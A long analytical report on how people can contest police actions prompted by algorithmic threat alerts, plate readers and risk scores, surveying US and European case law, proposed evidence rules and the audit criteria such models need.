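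An officer's past conduct can also help someone contest the officer's account. Prosecutors must disclose evidence they hold that seriously damages a police witness's credibility, such as a record of lying, although public access to disciplinary files varies by state. The equivalent for a model is a log of its false alerts. Such a log could be more informative than any personnel file, since one model may produce thousands of alerts across many agencies, but it exists only if someone recorded whether each alert was correct. Winters cites a finding by Chicago's inspector general that nobody had evaluated versions 2 to 5 of the city's risk model.

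Finally, a person can sue the officer for damages under Section 1983, a federal civil rights law that covers officials who violate constitutional rights. A court cannot order software to pay damages, so the person has to sue someone else instead. The Kenwood students have named the vendor, Omnilert, as a defendant, but a vendor can reply that it sent a picture and the police chose how to respond.

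### When everyone can say they acted reasonably

Police relied on bad computer data long before they had threat-assessment models. In July 2004, an investigator in Coffee County, Alabama, asked whether Bennie Herring had any outstanding warrants. A clerk in neighbouring Dale County found one in her database. Officers arrested Herring, searched him and his truck, and found methamphetamine and a pistol. Within 15 minutes the clerk discovered that a court had recalled the warrant five months earlier and that nobody had updated the database.

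In *Herring v. United States* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that prosecutors could use the drugs and the gun as evidence, even though it assumed that the arrest had violated the Fourth Amendment. The majority reasoned that courts exclude evidence to deter police misconduct, that the arresting officers had done nothing wrong, and that the record-keeping mistake was isolated negligence. Herring therefore got no remedy in his criminal trial for the assumed violation.

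*Herring* is an imperfect guide to false alerts because excluding evidence only helps people on whom police find some. It would not help a boy carrying only a packet of crisps. The majority also left room to exclude evidence after "recurring or systemic negligence", which may suit software errors better than clerical ones, because a model that mistakes one umbrella for a gun will probably mistake similar umbrellas wherever it runs. But to prove such a pattern, a defendant would need records of false alerts about other people, which the vendor or the police hold.

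An earlier ruling, which *Herring* discusses, excused police who relied on a mistake by court staff, partly because court staff had no reason to undermine the Fourth Amendment. A vendor does not closely resemble either police or court staff, because its employees are not police officers but the company earns its money by satisfying the police.

Claims for damages run into a similar problem. Suppose a model labels a man's telephone as a gun, a dispatcher passes on the alert and officers hold him at gunpoint. The man can't sue the software that made the original mistake. The officers believed the dispatcher, who followed procedure, and if everyone involved acted reasonably on what they knew, there may have been no constitutional violation. Under Section 1983, the city is liable only if its own policy, custom or inadequate training caused such a violation.

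Institutions can also make it harder to find out who is responsible. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes in which people challenged those who built or used an AI system. It identifies six kinds of response to these challenges, including denying responsibility and avoiding scrutiny. The study selected well-documented cases, many of them prominent, so it shows that these tactics exist but not how common they are.

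Fresno, California, was an early example of how a secret score could enter the reasonable-officer test. By 2016 its police were using Beware, an Intrado product that searched arrest reports, property records, commercial databases and social media posts, then rated people and addresses green, yellow or red. Nextgov's *How Police Departments Can Evaluate Threats by Using an Algorithm* describes a call about a man threatening his former girlfriend. Beware rated him red, which led police to respond more patiently and call in a negotiator. The man, who had a gun, surrendered.

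A city councilman, Clinton Olivier, then asked the police chief to look him up. Olivier was rated green, but his house was rated yellow, possibly because of someone who had lived there before him. He objected that officers would treat whoever came out of the house "in his boxer shorts as the yellow guy". The chief said officers on the street never saw the scores, though in the negotiator's case they had evidently heard about the red rating. Officers who knew of a yellow or red rating and shot someone at that address could have cited the rating as part of what a reasonable officer would have considered. Nobody in Fresno could have said whether the rating was deserved, because Intrado treated its method as a trade secret and did not explain it even to the police.

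### What Denise Green could contest

Denise Green's case went better for her than that hypothetical suggests, because the mistake was easy to see. One night in March 2009, a plate reader on a San Francisco police car read the 3 in her number, 5SOW350, as a 7. The camera's picture was too blurry for the officer in the car to check the plate, and he had a suspect in custody, so he radioed the number to other units. The dispatcher confirmed that 5SOW750 was wanted and belonged to a grey GMC truck, but Green was driving a burgundy Lexus.

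Sergeant Ja Han Kim saw the Lexus and matched the first three characters of the plate. He followed Green and waited behind her at a red light with nothing blocking his view, but did not read the rest of the plate. After other officers arrived, at least four of them held Green at gunpoint while Kim handcuffed her on her knees. They searched her and the car before anyone ran her actual plate number. The ABA Journal's *City faces suit over police stop based on license-plate reader error* reports that she learned the reason for the stop by overhearing one officer ask "It's not a seven?" and another reply that it was "three five zero".

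San Francisco trained its officers to check an alert by looking at the plate and then confirming that the number was wanted. The dispatcher's check covered only the second step. It couldn't have caught the misreading, because the dispatcher looked up the misread number and the database returned accurate information about somebody else's truck.

A trial judge ruled for the police without a trial. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, sent the case back because a jury could find that the stop, the arrest and the force were all unlawful. San Francisco had no rule about whether the officer with the camera or the officer making the stop should look at the plate. Kim, who made the stop, had assumed that his colleague had done it, although his colleague had never said so. He admitted that reading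 the whole plate would have removed his grounds for the stop.

Green could contest the stop without knowing why the plate reader had confused a 3 with a 7, because both sides agreed that it sometimes made such mistakes and the correct number was on her car. She objected that the officers had not used an existing police procedure to check the reading. EFF read the ruling as notice that police may not pull someone over on an unverified alert. That goes slightly further than the opinion, because San Francisco had conceded the point and the judges did not need to settle it.

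Pi and colleagues recommend this kind of challenge, in which people frame their complaint around procedural rights instead of fighting only over the technology. This is sensible for anyone without an expert, but it leaves the model unexamined. The *Green* ruling gave San Francisco a good reason to decide who must look at the plate, but it did not require anyone to find out how often the plate reader was wrong.

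The approach also depends on no one having checked the alert. The Ninth Circuit said that if the first officer had looked at the plate and misread it, Kim's reliance on him would "certainly be reasonable". Green would then have had no claim against Kim for the stop, though she could still have disputed the force. Human review could therefore make a stop harder to contest, because officers who act on a false alert would have a better excuse if a vendor's analyst had approved it than if they had trusted the software alone. The rule Kim relied on concerns fellow officers, so a court would still have to decide whether it extends to a company's employees.

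A later case arose in June 2019, when Los Angeles police followed Hasmik Chinaryan's car for about ten minutes because its plates belonged to a Dodge Ram. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles had mistakenly issued her plates that were one digit off. About a dozen officers and a helicopter took part in the stop. Officers made Chinaryan lie face down in the road, held her teenage daughter and a friend at gunpoint, and handcuffed all three. The women conceded that police had grounds to stop the car but argued that the tactics were unjustified.

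In *Chinaryan v. City of Los Angeles* (2024), the Ninth Circuit agreed that a jury could find the officers liable. It held that *Green* and an earlier case had clearly established that officers can be liable for a stop of this kind based only on a suspicion that the car is stolen. A jury had already cleared the city on the claim that it failed to train its officers properly. The Department of Motor Vehicles was not a defendant, so the lawsuit concerned how police responded to the wrong data, not who produced it.

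Green's and Chinaryan's success in court would be hard to repeat after a gun alert. The court said police may use guns and handcuffs during a stop in certain circumstances, including when they have information that the suspect is armed. Police had no such information about either woman, but a gun alert provides it. A person whom police restrain after an alert has to show that it was unreasonable to believe it, for example because a reviewer had cancelled it. If nobody cancelled it and the picture was ambiguous, the officers have a strong defence.

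### Officers are opaque too

The comparison so far makes police officers seem easier to contest than they are. An officer explains a stop afterwards, when he knows what he has to justify, and people can explain away almost any contrary fact. The mismatch between Green's Lexus and a grey truck could have warned Kim that the plate number was wrong. The defence treated it as a sign of further wrongdoing, since a thief might have put stolen plates on the car. In Los Angeles, the stolen car carried a tracking device, and when the police receiver picked up no signal from Chinaryan's car, the officer noted that thieves can disable trackers. When her car's identification number matched her husband's registration, another officer suggested that somebody had swapped the number.

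Each of these explanations was possible, and the officers may have believed them. But nobody can directly check whether an officer's reason came before or after the decision, and the law does not require anyone to. FLETC, the federal government's police training organisation, tells officers that their actual beliefs are irrelevant under *Graham*, because a court asks only what a reasonable officer could have believed. Insisting on knowing the true cause of a model's output therefore demands more than courts demand of the police.

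Personal liability is also limited. Under the doctrine of qualified immunity, an official pays damages only if he violated a constitutional right and earlier law had made it clear that the conduct was unlawful. Officers can therefore escape liability for a real violation if no earlier case was similar enough. *Green* was unusually similar to Chinaryan's case, but the trial judge still granted the officers immunity. The appeals court reversed that decision and ordered a new trial in August 2024, more than five years after the stop.

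Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that an algorithm can be easier to examine than a person, because someone can change one input and see whether the output changes. An investigator could have removed the previous occupant from the data on Olivier's address and checked whether Beware still rated the house yellow. Nobody can replay that night in San Francisco with a white driver to see whether Kim would still have called for guns. He could answer that question under oath, but his honest answer might be wrong.

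The argument from rerunning the model is strong, and it applies to more than discrimination. An examiner can repeat the test thousands of times, varying the light, the object or the age of a record, without fatigue or memory of earlier answers affecting the model's output. Moore and colleagues, who object strongly to opaque systems, also think that AI could make human decisions more accountable if people can see what data it uses and what mistakes it makes.

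But the argument holds only if three things are available after the event. The first is the input exactly as the model received it. For a camera, that means the original frame, not a cropped or compressed screenshot. For a product like Beware, it means the records and posts as they stood that day, which are harder to obtain because posts disappear and databases change.

The examiner also needs the exact version of the model, with the threshold and other settings that applied at the time. Chicago went through six variations of its risk model, and running a person's record through the last one would not show why an earlier one gave him a high score.

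Someone independent must then have permission to run the system. Moore and colleagues ask for an intelligible explanation of the system's logic and for independent tests. They consider publishing the source code insufficient and generally unnecessary. Because of Intrado's secrecy, Olivier could have obtained neither the explanation nor the tests.

Even then, a rerun covers only the software's part of the decision. It could show that a brighter corridor would have prevented an alert, but not whether the officers would have drawn their weapons if the dispatcher had called the report unconfirmed. It also works only if people have prepared for it. A court can order an officer to testify even if his department never expected a complaint, but it cannot obtain a frame that the vendor has deleted.

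### The drug dog as a precedent

American courts already accept evidence from drug-detection dogs, which cannot explain their alerts. In 2006, a sheriff's dog named Aldo signalled that he smelled drugs at the door handle of Clayton Harris's truck in Florida. The officer, William Wheetley, searched the truck and found none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect, but did find ingredients for making methamphetamine. Aldo signalled at the same truck again while Harris was on bail, and that search found nothing of interest.

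Florida's highest court ruled that police could not rely on a drug dog without records of its performance in the field, including how often it had alerted when there were no drugs. The dog's handler, Wheetley, had kept records only of alerts that led to arrests. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Florida v. Harris* (2013, text at FindLaw). The justices preferred results from training and certification, where testers know which cars contain drugs. If a genuine organisation has tested the dog in a controlled setting, a court may presume that its alert justifies a search. The defendant must have a chance to argue that the tests were too easy, that the handler prompted the dog or that the conditions were unfamiliar.

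This is a promising model for software. People can test whether a dog finds hidden drugs without understanding how its nose works, and a court could likewise judge a gun detector by its results without following its calculations. A defendant could ask who ran the tests and whether the test conditions resembled those where the alert occurred, such as a badly lit corridor.

The comparison with drug dogs is inexact, though, and the differences sometimes favour the defendant. The justices distrusted field records because a dog that signals at an empty car may have smelled drugs that were there earlier. That explanation doesn't apply to a camera that detects guns. If officers search a boy straight away and find only crisps, the alert was almost certainly wrong, so field records of false alerts deserve more weight for cameras than for dogs. But missed guns are as hard to count as missed drugs,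 since nobody searches when there is no alert.

The justices also trusted police to want accurate dogs, because inaccurate ones waste time and create needless risks. The buyer of a gun detector has mixed incentives. A school may tolerate many false alerts for fear of missing one gun, while students bear much of the harm from the mistakes. A dog's ability also changes slowly. Aldo's certificate expired after a year, and he trained with Wheetley for four hours a week. A software update can change a detector's performance immediately, so a test result should expire whenever the vendor changes the model.

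The case also didn't involve force. Aldo's signal only had to establish a fair probability that a search would find drugs or evidence of a crime. A detector accurate enough to justify searching a truck may not be accurate enough to justify pointing a rifle at a teenager, and the Supreme Court didn't say in *Harris* how courts should set the higher standard.

Harris lost partly because his lawyer had not disputed Aldo's training at the original hearing. On appeal, Harris asked whether the handler had known where the drugs were during the dog's tests, but it was too late to raise the question. His lawyer had known about the dog, though, and could question its handler in court. A person whom police stop because of a score may have to find out that the score exists before anyone can ask how it was tested.

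## When have courts let people inspect the system?

Someone who does learn about the score usually needs a court order to examine the software behind it, since vendors protect their software as a trade secret (information that is valuable because competitors don't have it). American judges have mostly refused to order this. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) identifies 24 criminal cases with disputes over access to the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them.

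### Twenty-four fights over a DNA program

Cybergenetics' TrueAllele software analyzes samples that mix several people's DNA, such as a swab from a gun that many people have handled, and produces a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means that the sample would be 1,000 times more probable if the defendant's DNA were in it than if it were not. The result depends on choices such as how many people to assume in the mixture, which parts of the DNA to include and how to treat faint signals. The source code shows how the programmers implemented those choices.

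American judges screen scientific evidence before a jury hears it. Under the older *Frye* test, they ask whether experts in the field generally accept the method. Under *Daubert*, which federal courts and many states now follow, they also consider whether anyone can test the method and how often it errs. In the survey, all three state courts that applied *Daubert* refused disclosure, as did 12 of the 13 that applied *Frye*, even though *Daubert* ought to help a defendant who wants to test a program. Nebraska's highest court expressly declined to require independent testing of the code. The only federal court in the survey granted disclosure.

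The survey covers only one product, TrueAllele, and the cases influenced one another, so it doesn't give a refusal rate for software in general. When a dispute reached a New Jersey appeals court, prosecutors could cite rulings from eighteen other jurisdictions that had accepted TrueAllele. The judges called these rulings a "house of cards" because each had relied uncritically on evidence from the developer.

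Cen and colleagues attribute the refusals to a circular requirement. A defendant must show why he needs the code before the company has any duty to disclose it. The most convincing reason would be a mistake in the code, but he can't identify one until he has read it. They call this the "privatization of proof", because a private company holds the evidence and can demand that the defendant justify seeing it.

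In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*, a 2015 California appeal, the defence needed expertise to make a sensible request for TrueAllele's source code, but that expertise counted against the request. A trial judge had ordered Cybergenetics to disclose the code, and the appeals court cancelled the order. The court thought the defence's claim to need the code was undercut by a defence declaration that showed a good understanding of TrueAllele's method, and by patents and published articles that described the method.

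This reasoning is flawed because one description can fit many different programs. "The software raises an alert when an object's score exceeds a threshold" accurately describes both a gun detector with a threshold of 0.6 and one with a threshold of 0.9, but the first will send police to far more false alarms, such as umbrellas mistaken for guns.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code, along with bug reports, change logs and the records behind its validation studies. The court had the example of FST, a similar DNA program whose code a federal judge in New York had ordered disclosed in 2016. Reviewers of that code discovered that FST left some parts of the DNA out of its calculation, which nobody could have learned from its documentation. According to Cen and colleagues, this omission later proved to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

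The court also noted that Cybergenetics or law enforcement had carried out 35 of the 36 validation studies of TrueAllele, and that Mark Perlin, who developed the program, had written six of the seven peer-reviewed articles. Every study predated the version that analysed the sample in Pickett's case. The judges saw no sense in relying on the developer's evidence to deny the defence a chance to rebut it.

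Defendants in all three successful cases could point to errors that reviewers had found in comparable software. Such findings can help later defendants, but the first defendant is at a disadvantage because there is no earlier inspection to cite. Pickett avoided this problem because a judge in another state had already allowed an inspection of a different program.

An order granting access to the code may still be of little use to the defence if the conditions are too strict. Cybergenetics had offered to let Pickett's experts read the code at the prosecutor's office under video surveillance. They could take handwritten notes but could not use electronic devices. They would also have needed $3 million of insurance and faced an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach. The court found that these terms would make meaningful review impossible.

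Courts that refused inspection had a reasonable argument, which the Supreme Court accepted for drug dogs, that good results in fair tests can be enough reason to trust a system. The argument fails when the developer runs the tests or when the tests cover an older version. It is also weaker for DNA software than for gun detectors, because nobody can check a single likelihood ratio against the truth, while a search soon shows whether a gun alert was right. A court would often learn more from a log of what those searches found than from a gun detector's source code.

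In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court refused for another reason. The majority held that an analyst was involved enough in setting up TrueAllele and reviewing its results that cross-examining Perlin was enough for the defence. A concurring judge disagreed on this point and quoted Perlin's own testimony: "TrueAllele does the work, we don't". A vendor that employs people to check gun alerts could use the majority's argument, although those people can only describe what they saw in the picture and can't explain why the software flagged it.

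### What Eric Loomis could see

*State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned the prison sentence of Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to two charges arising from a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin. A report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a person is to offend again. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores, among other factors, when he ruled out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years.

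Loomis could see the scores, the 21 facts about his criminal history that went into them, his answers to a questionnaire and a guide that the vendor, Northpointe, had published for practitioners. He could not see how much weight each fact carried, how the program combined them or which group of people it compared him with. He argued that the secrecy violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure, because it kept him from challenging the program's scientific validity.

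The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that the information Loomis had was enough, because he could correct factual errors about himself and argue that the scores were wrong, and because studies from other states had found the program reasonably accurate. Loomis could therefore have shown that the report listed a conviction he didn't have, but not that the program gave too much weight to a conviction he did have. Nor could he have shown that it suited offenders in New York, where one of the studies took place, better than those in Wisconsin. The court did acknowledge that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on people in Wisconsin.

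The court required that judges receive a written warning with every COMPAS score, but it did not order disclosure. The warning states that the vendor keeps its method secret, that the scores rest on data about groups and that no Wisconsin study exists. Eaglin, in *Opening the Black Box*, notes that the decision gave voice to critics of these programs even though Loomis lost on both secrecy and a separate complaint that the program considered his sex.

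A warning does not let the defendant test a score, but it can make the person relying on the score more careful. That might help more before a police stop than at a sentencing, where the judge already has a full report and time to read it. For example, a warning that very few of the county's gun alerts required police notification could have helped the officers on their way to Kenwood High School.

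### A match that was only a lead

Police often use software to find a suspect and then build their case on other evidence, which lets prosecutors argue that the software no longer matters. New Jersey's appeals court rejected that argument in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). After a robbery, investigators sent surveillance images to the New York Police Department, whose facial recognition search identified Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses then picked him out of sets of photographs. Arteaga asked for information about the search, including the software's error rates, any edits to the image and the other candidates it had returned. The trial judge refused, but the appeals court reversed, relying partly on *Pickett*.

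A lawyer could use much of what Arteaga wanted without knowing anything about neural networks. A list of other candidates could help the lawyer argue that somebody else committed the crime, and an edited image raises the question of what the analyst changed. The ruling also matters for threat-assessment models because police had used the match only to decide where to look next, and a gun alert has the same role in a stop.

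*Arteaga* and the TrueAllele cases are about evidence of a crime, and *Loomis* is about a sentence. The software did not prompt the use of force in any of them. The rulings on Denise Green and Hasmik Chinaryan come closer. Police held Green at gunpoint because of a misread plate, and Chinaryan because of a records error. But the courts decided those cases on what the officers did with the information, and neither woman needed to inspect a system to win her appeal.

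### Courts that stopped a system or opened it completely

Outside criminal law, some judges have addressed challenges to secret algorithms without making the algorithms public. Houston's school district used a secret formula, EVAAS, to rate teachers by their pupils' test scores and dismiss those with low ratings. When the teachers sued, their expert saw part of the source code under a protective order but couldn't reproduce any of the scores, because each depended on every other teacher's data. The judge decided in 2017 that the proper remedy for such a policy was to overturn it, "while leaving the trade secrets intact". The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

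That solution suits some enforcement decisions well. A court could let a school district keep using its gun detector without making the vendor reveal its secrets, but forbid anyone to send armed officers in response to an alert until someone has confirmed the gun from other evidence. The Kenwood students want roughly this kind of order. The weakness of this solution is that nobody learns why the software failed, and another district may soon buy it.

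In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), which Cen and colleagues treat as a success story, disabled people in Idaho challenged a tool that had cut their care budgets. They obtained its training data, the weight of every variable and the inputs and outputs for each person. They also asked for the state's tests for accuracy and bias, but the state had never done any. The state had built this fairly simple tool itself, so there was no vendor to oppose disclosure. A police force that buys a neural network would find it much harder to comply with similar requests.

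Agencies also avoid disclosure by arguing that a human made the decision. Canadian immigration officers use a spreadsheet tool called Chinook, which displays visa applications side by side and offers ready-made reasons for refusal. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), the court accepted that Chinook only organised information for a human decision-maker and that how it did this was therefore irrelevant. The government had deleted the spreadsheets, as it did every day. The judge criticised this practice but did not forbid it.

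From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used a program called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud with no human involvement. The state's auditor later found that 93% of more than 22,000 determinations involved no fraud. When people sued, officials argued that the program had made the decisions. A federal appeals court replied that the officials had put the program in place and knowingly enforced its results.

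After a gun alert, police could argue that the software only sent a picture and an officer decided what to do, or that the officer only responded to the software. The first argument keeps the model out of the lawsuit and the second excuses the officer, so judges should be wary when police make both in the same case.

### A three-part test for judges

Cen and colleagues propose a test that judges could apply before trial, based on the principles they already use to decide whether a request for evidence is relevant and proportionate. Their examples concern copyright and hiring, but the Kenwood lawsuit shows how the test might work after a use of force.

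**The first step** is to compare what each side has, including the model, data, documents, logs, experts and computing power. The request fails if the person could prove the claim without more access, or couldn't prove it even with everything the other side has. If the students claim that the officers used unreasonable force, the model's parameters would not help, because that claim depends mostly on what the officers saw and what the dispatcher told them. If the students claim that Omnilert sold a defective product, they can't prove it without access but might be able to with it. The same request could therefore fail in one part of a lawsuit and succeed in another.

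**The second step** weighs the benefit of the requested access to the person asking against the risk to the company. The judge compares this ratio with the ratio for a baseline, which is the least access that would allow the person to reproduce the elements of the claim:

requested benefit ÷ requested risk ≥ baseline benefit ÷ baseline risk

"Benefit" here means roughly what it would cost the person to obtain the equivalent without the company's help. "Risk" is the company's possible loss, adjusted for how likely it is. For the claim against Omnilert, the baseline might be permission to run the original image and variations of it through the version of the software that raised the alert.

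To illustrate the formula with invented figures, suppose the baseline is worth $100,000 to the students and carries a risk of $10,000 for Omnilert, a ratio of 10. If the students also ask for the model's parameters, the total benefit rises to $400,000 and the total risk to $80,000. The ratio falls to 5, so the request fails even though the benefit still exceeds the risk. If Omnilert then found a safer way to run the baseline tests and cut their risk to $1,000, the ratio to beat would rise to 100, making it harder for the students to get anything beyond the baseline.

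This is acceptable if the minimum is enough to prove the claim. The formula guarantees that minimum, since a request for the baseline always equals the baseline. But if a judge sets the baseline too low, the calculation will support the mistake. The figures would also be guesses, and the company would supply most of the information about its own risk.

**The third step** lets the company propose an alternative, such as supervised tests on its own computers. The alternative must be just as useful for proving the claim and must not worsen the ratio. A company that refuses all access could accept an adverse inference, meaning that the jury may assume the missing evidence would have hurt it. Trade secrecy counts as a risk in the second step and a reason for safeguards in the third, but it doesn't defeat a request by itself. This test would have changed the argument in *Chubbs*, where the judges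 asked whether the defence had enough information about the method and didn't have to ask how much a supervised inspection would harm Cybergenetics.

### Proposed Rule 707

Federal judges have considered a narrower reform. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's testimony to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts and apply reliable methods reliably. A lawyer can avoid these requirements by presenting a computer's conclusion without calling an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would hold such "machine-generated evidence" to the same standard, except when it comes from simple instruments such as thermometers.

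The committee that drafts the evidence rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice dissenting. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, public comments closed in February 2026, and in June the committee above the drafting committee sent the proposal back for further study.

Critics objected to the rule for different reasons. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that "machine-generated", read literally, covers any computer printout. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, feared that judges would start excluding surveillance footage and location data that they now routinely admit. Others expected the cost of technical experts to favour whichever side had more money. Written testimony to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) complained that the rule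 would make judges adapt standards written for human experts to models, when the committee could write suitable ones itself.

The Justice Department argued in a 13-page letter that existing rules are sufficient, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Civil and criminal lawyers replied that judges were already accepting AI evidence at face value. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions". This addresses much of the complaint about vagueness, because the new term covers a system's claim that an object is a gun but not a camera's recording of a corridor.

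Her wording does not settle every case. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that speakers at expert panels in October 2026 still struggled to separate AI output from ordinary uses of software. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reports that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already said that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect.

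If it ever did, the rule would give opponents of a program some leverage over vendors. The side offering the evidence would probably have to produce error rates, validation studies and details of the training data to show reliability. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) predicts that vendors will resist. A prosecutor relying only on a gunfire detector's output to prove where a shot came from would have to obtain that material or do without the output.

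The rule would do little for someone whom police restrained by mistake. It concerns what a party may use to prove a fact at trial, but the police would offer a false gun alert to explain why they believed there was a gun, not to prove that there was one. The federal evidence rules, except those on privileged information, also don't bind a judge deciding at a preliminary hearing whether police had grounds for a search.

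Ontario's rules committee has proposed that parties in civil cases who rely on AI-generated evidence disclose the system, the prompts they used and how its developers trained it, as Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) explains. The proposal was with the province's attorney general in November 2026. It is more direct than Rule 707, under which a party would disclose these details only if a judge found the evidence unreliable without them.

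### European courts put the burden on the user

European judges have been more willing to ask whether an agency may use a system that it cannot explain or check. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the campaigner Ed Bridges challenged the force's use of live facial recognition to scan crowds in Cardiff. The Court of Appeal of England and Wales found the use unlawful on several grounds, including the force's breach of its duty as a public body to consider how its actions affect people of different races and sexes.

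The police had never satisfied themselves that the software wasn't biased. They couldn't examine the pictures used to train it because the manufacturer considered the details commercially confidential. The judges understood the manufacturer's position but held that it did not release the police from their duty. The judges also did not think it was enough for an officer to check each match, since people also misidentify faces.

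Bridges won this point without showing that the software was biased, and the court did not find that it was. This avoids the circle. The police lost in *Bridges* because they lacked the information, whereas in *Chubbs* the same lack had defeated the defence. Police forces therefore have a good reason to insist on access before they sign a contract, while the vendor still wants the sale. However, the duty is only to inquire, so a force that arranged a proper test could comply without letting the public see the model.

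In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice considered a law that let authorities screen airline passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime by comparing them with "pre-determined" criteria. The court held that this wording ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention and review. It added that if a program is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why it flagged someone, which could deprive that person of an effective remedy in court.

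The court was interpreting one law about passenger data, and its ruling does not ban neural networks in policing. A gun detector whose parameters stay fixed between updates does not change its own criteria. But the court's concern about remedies still applies to it, because a fixed neural network can be as hard to understand as one that keeps learning.

A third case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit check had actually used her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed list of every step would not be enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome could help.

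The court also ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see. There was no such independent review in *Loomis*.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* has limited reach in policing because it rests on the General Data Protection Regulation, which doesn't cover police work against crime. A separate directive does, but its right of access has no equivalent clause about the logic of a decision. The regulation can apply to a private firm, but its right to an explanation of that logic covers decisions made solely by automated means. If a security guard genuinely reviews an alert before acting on it, the person he detains may have no right to an explanation of the software.

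### Evidence in place of explanations

An explanation can also be clear but useless in a dispute. Suppose a vendor tells a student that its software flagged him because of the angle of his hand and the shape of the object in it. He understands the alert but can't tell whether the explanation is true, or whether the software would have flagged another student in the same pose. Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that people instead need evidentiary rights, which are legal rights to the material they need to test a decision.

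His main proposal is "counterfactual interrogation", a right for the affected person to rerun the system with changed inputs without seeing the model itself. Kleinberg and colleagues suggested such reruns for detecting discrimination. The student, for instance, could ask for a rerun of the original picture with a telephone in place of the crisp bag. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an explanation may already describe how different data would have changed the result, but the company chooses the comparison and will naturally pick one that makes its decision look sensible.

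Stewart wants the right to apply before a lawsuit, so that people could use it in an ordinary appeal without hiring a lawyer. The tests would give them reasons to ask a judge for more access, which would avoid the circular problem that Cen and colleagues describe. In high-risk fields, he would route access through licensed representatives. This is essential for gun detectors, because unlimited queries would let someone learn how to carry a gun past the camera.

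To support the proposal, Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithms from 19 countries, on subjects from hiring to criminal justice. In the disputes that had ended, people who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, while those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. Success included a settlement of at least $50,000, a court victory or a regulator's finding against the organisation.

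The contrast is striking, but the evidence for it is weak. Only 11 cases without access had ended, and another 17 were ongoing. If all 17 succeeded, the rate would rise from 9% to 64%. Stewart coded every case himself. He rechecked 50 of them two weeks later with similar results, but nobody else checked his coding. He also miscalculates the success rate with full access, writing that it returns to 97% once he excludes six failed cases against online platforms. By his own counts, all 45 of the remaining cases succeeded.

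His rule for borderline cases creates a deeper problem. He counted people as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about a system, such as that it penalised applicants over 50, and as having no access if their claim remained general. People with strong cases can usually be specific, so strong cases would tend to fall into the first group and weak ones into the second even if access made no difference. Judges are also more likely to order disclosure in cases that already look promising. Stewart accepts that this selection almost certainly explains part of the pattern, and he presents his figures as a diagnosis, not as proof that access causes success.

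The argument for evidentiary rights doesn't depend on those percentages, because it is fair to let people test a claim that an authority uses against them, whether or not most of them would win. Nobody had let Loomis find out whether his scores were wrong, but Pickett's lawyers could argue for disclosure because someone had inspected a similar program.

Someone whom police have restrained, though, faces two obstacles, which Stewart calls gates. The person must first obtain the evidence, and the law must then recognise a claim based on it. In Stewart's six platform cases, people had full information about the algorithms but lost because an American law shields platforms from liability for what users post. Police who reasonably believed a false alert have a similar protection, so the student might prove that the software mistakes crisp bags for guns and still lose against the officers who handcuffed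 him. His tests would help him more against the vendor that sold the software, or against a school district that kept using it after earlier false alerts.

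## What must an audit of a threat-assessment model examine?

Rerunning one picture can show why an alert went wrong, but showing that a vendor sold a poor product, or that a school district ignored a pattern of mistakes, requires knowing how the system performs over thousands of cases. An audit is meant to find this out through a structured examination of the system against stated criteria by someone other than its builder. For a threat-assessment model, the audit has to cover everything from the records the developers used to what officers did after an alert.

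| What to examine | What the auditor has to find out |
|---|---|
| The target | What did the developers record as a "threat", and how does that differ from danger? |
| The data | Whose outcomes are missing, and did earlier use of the system shape the records? |
| Error rates | At the threshold in use, how many alerts are false and how many threats does the system miss? |
| The test | How many independent trials support those rates, for which people, in what light and on which version? |
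| The chain after an alert | What do reviewers approve, what do dispatchers tell officers, and what force follows? |

### What the developers counted as a threat

Nobody can record danger directly, so developers train a model on a substitute. For a gun detector, the substitute is usually someone's judgement that a picture shows a gun. That label can apply to a toy or a school police officer's pistol, but not to a loaded gun hidden in a rucksack. For a risk score, the substitute is often an arrest, a charge or an officer's report. These are weaker evidence of danger, because an arrest shows that police suspected someone, not that the person did anything.

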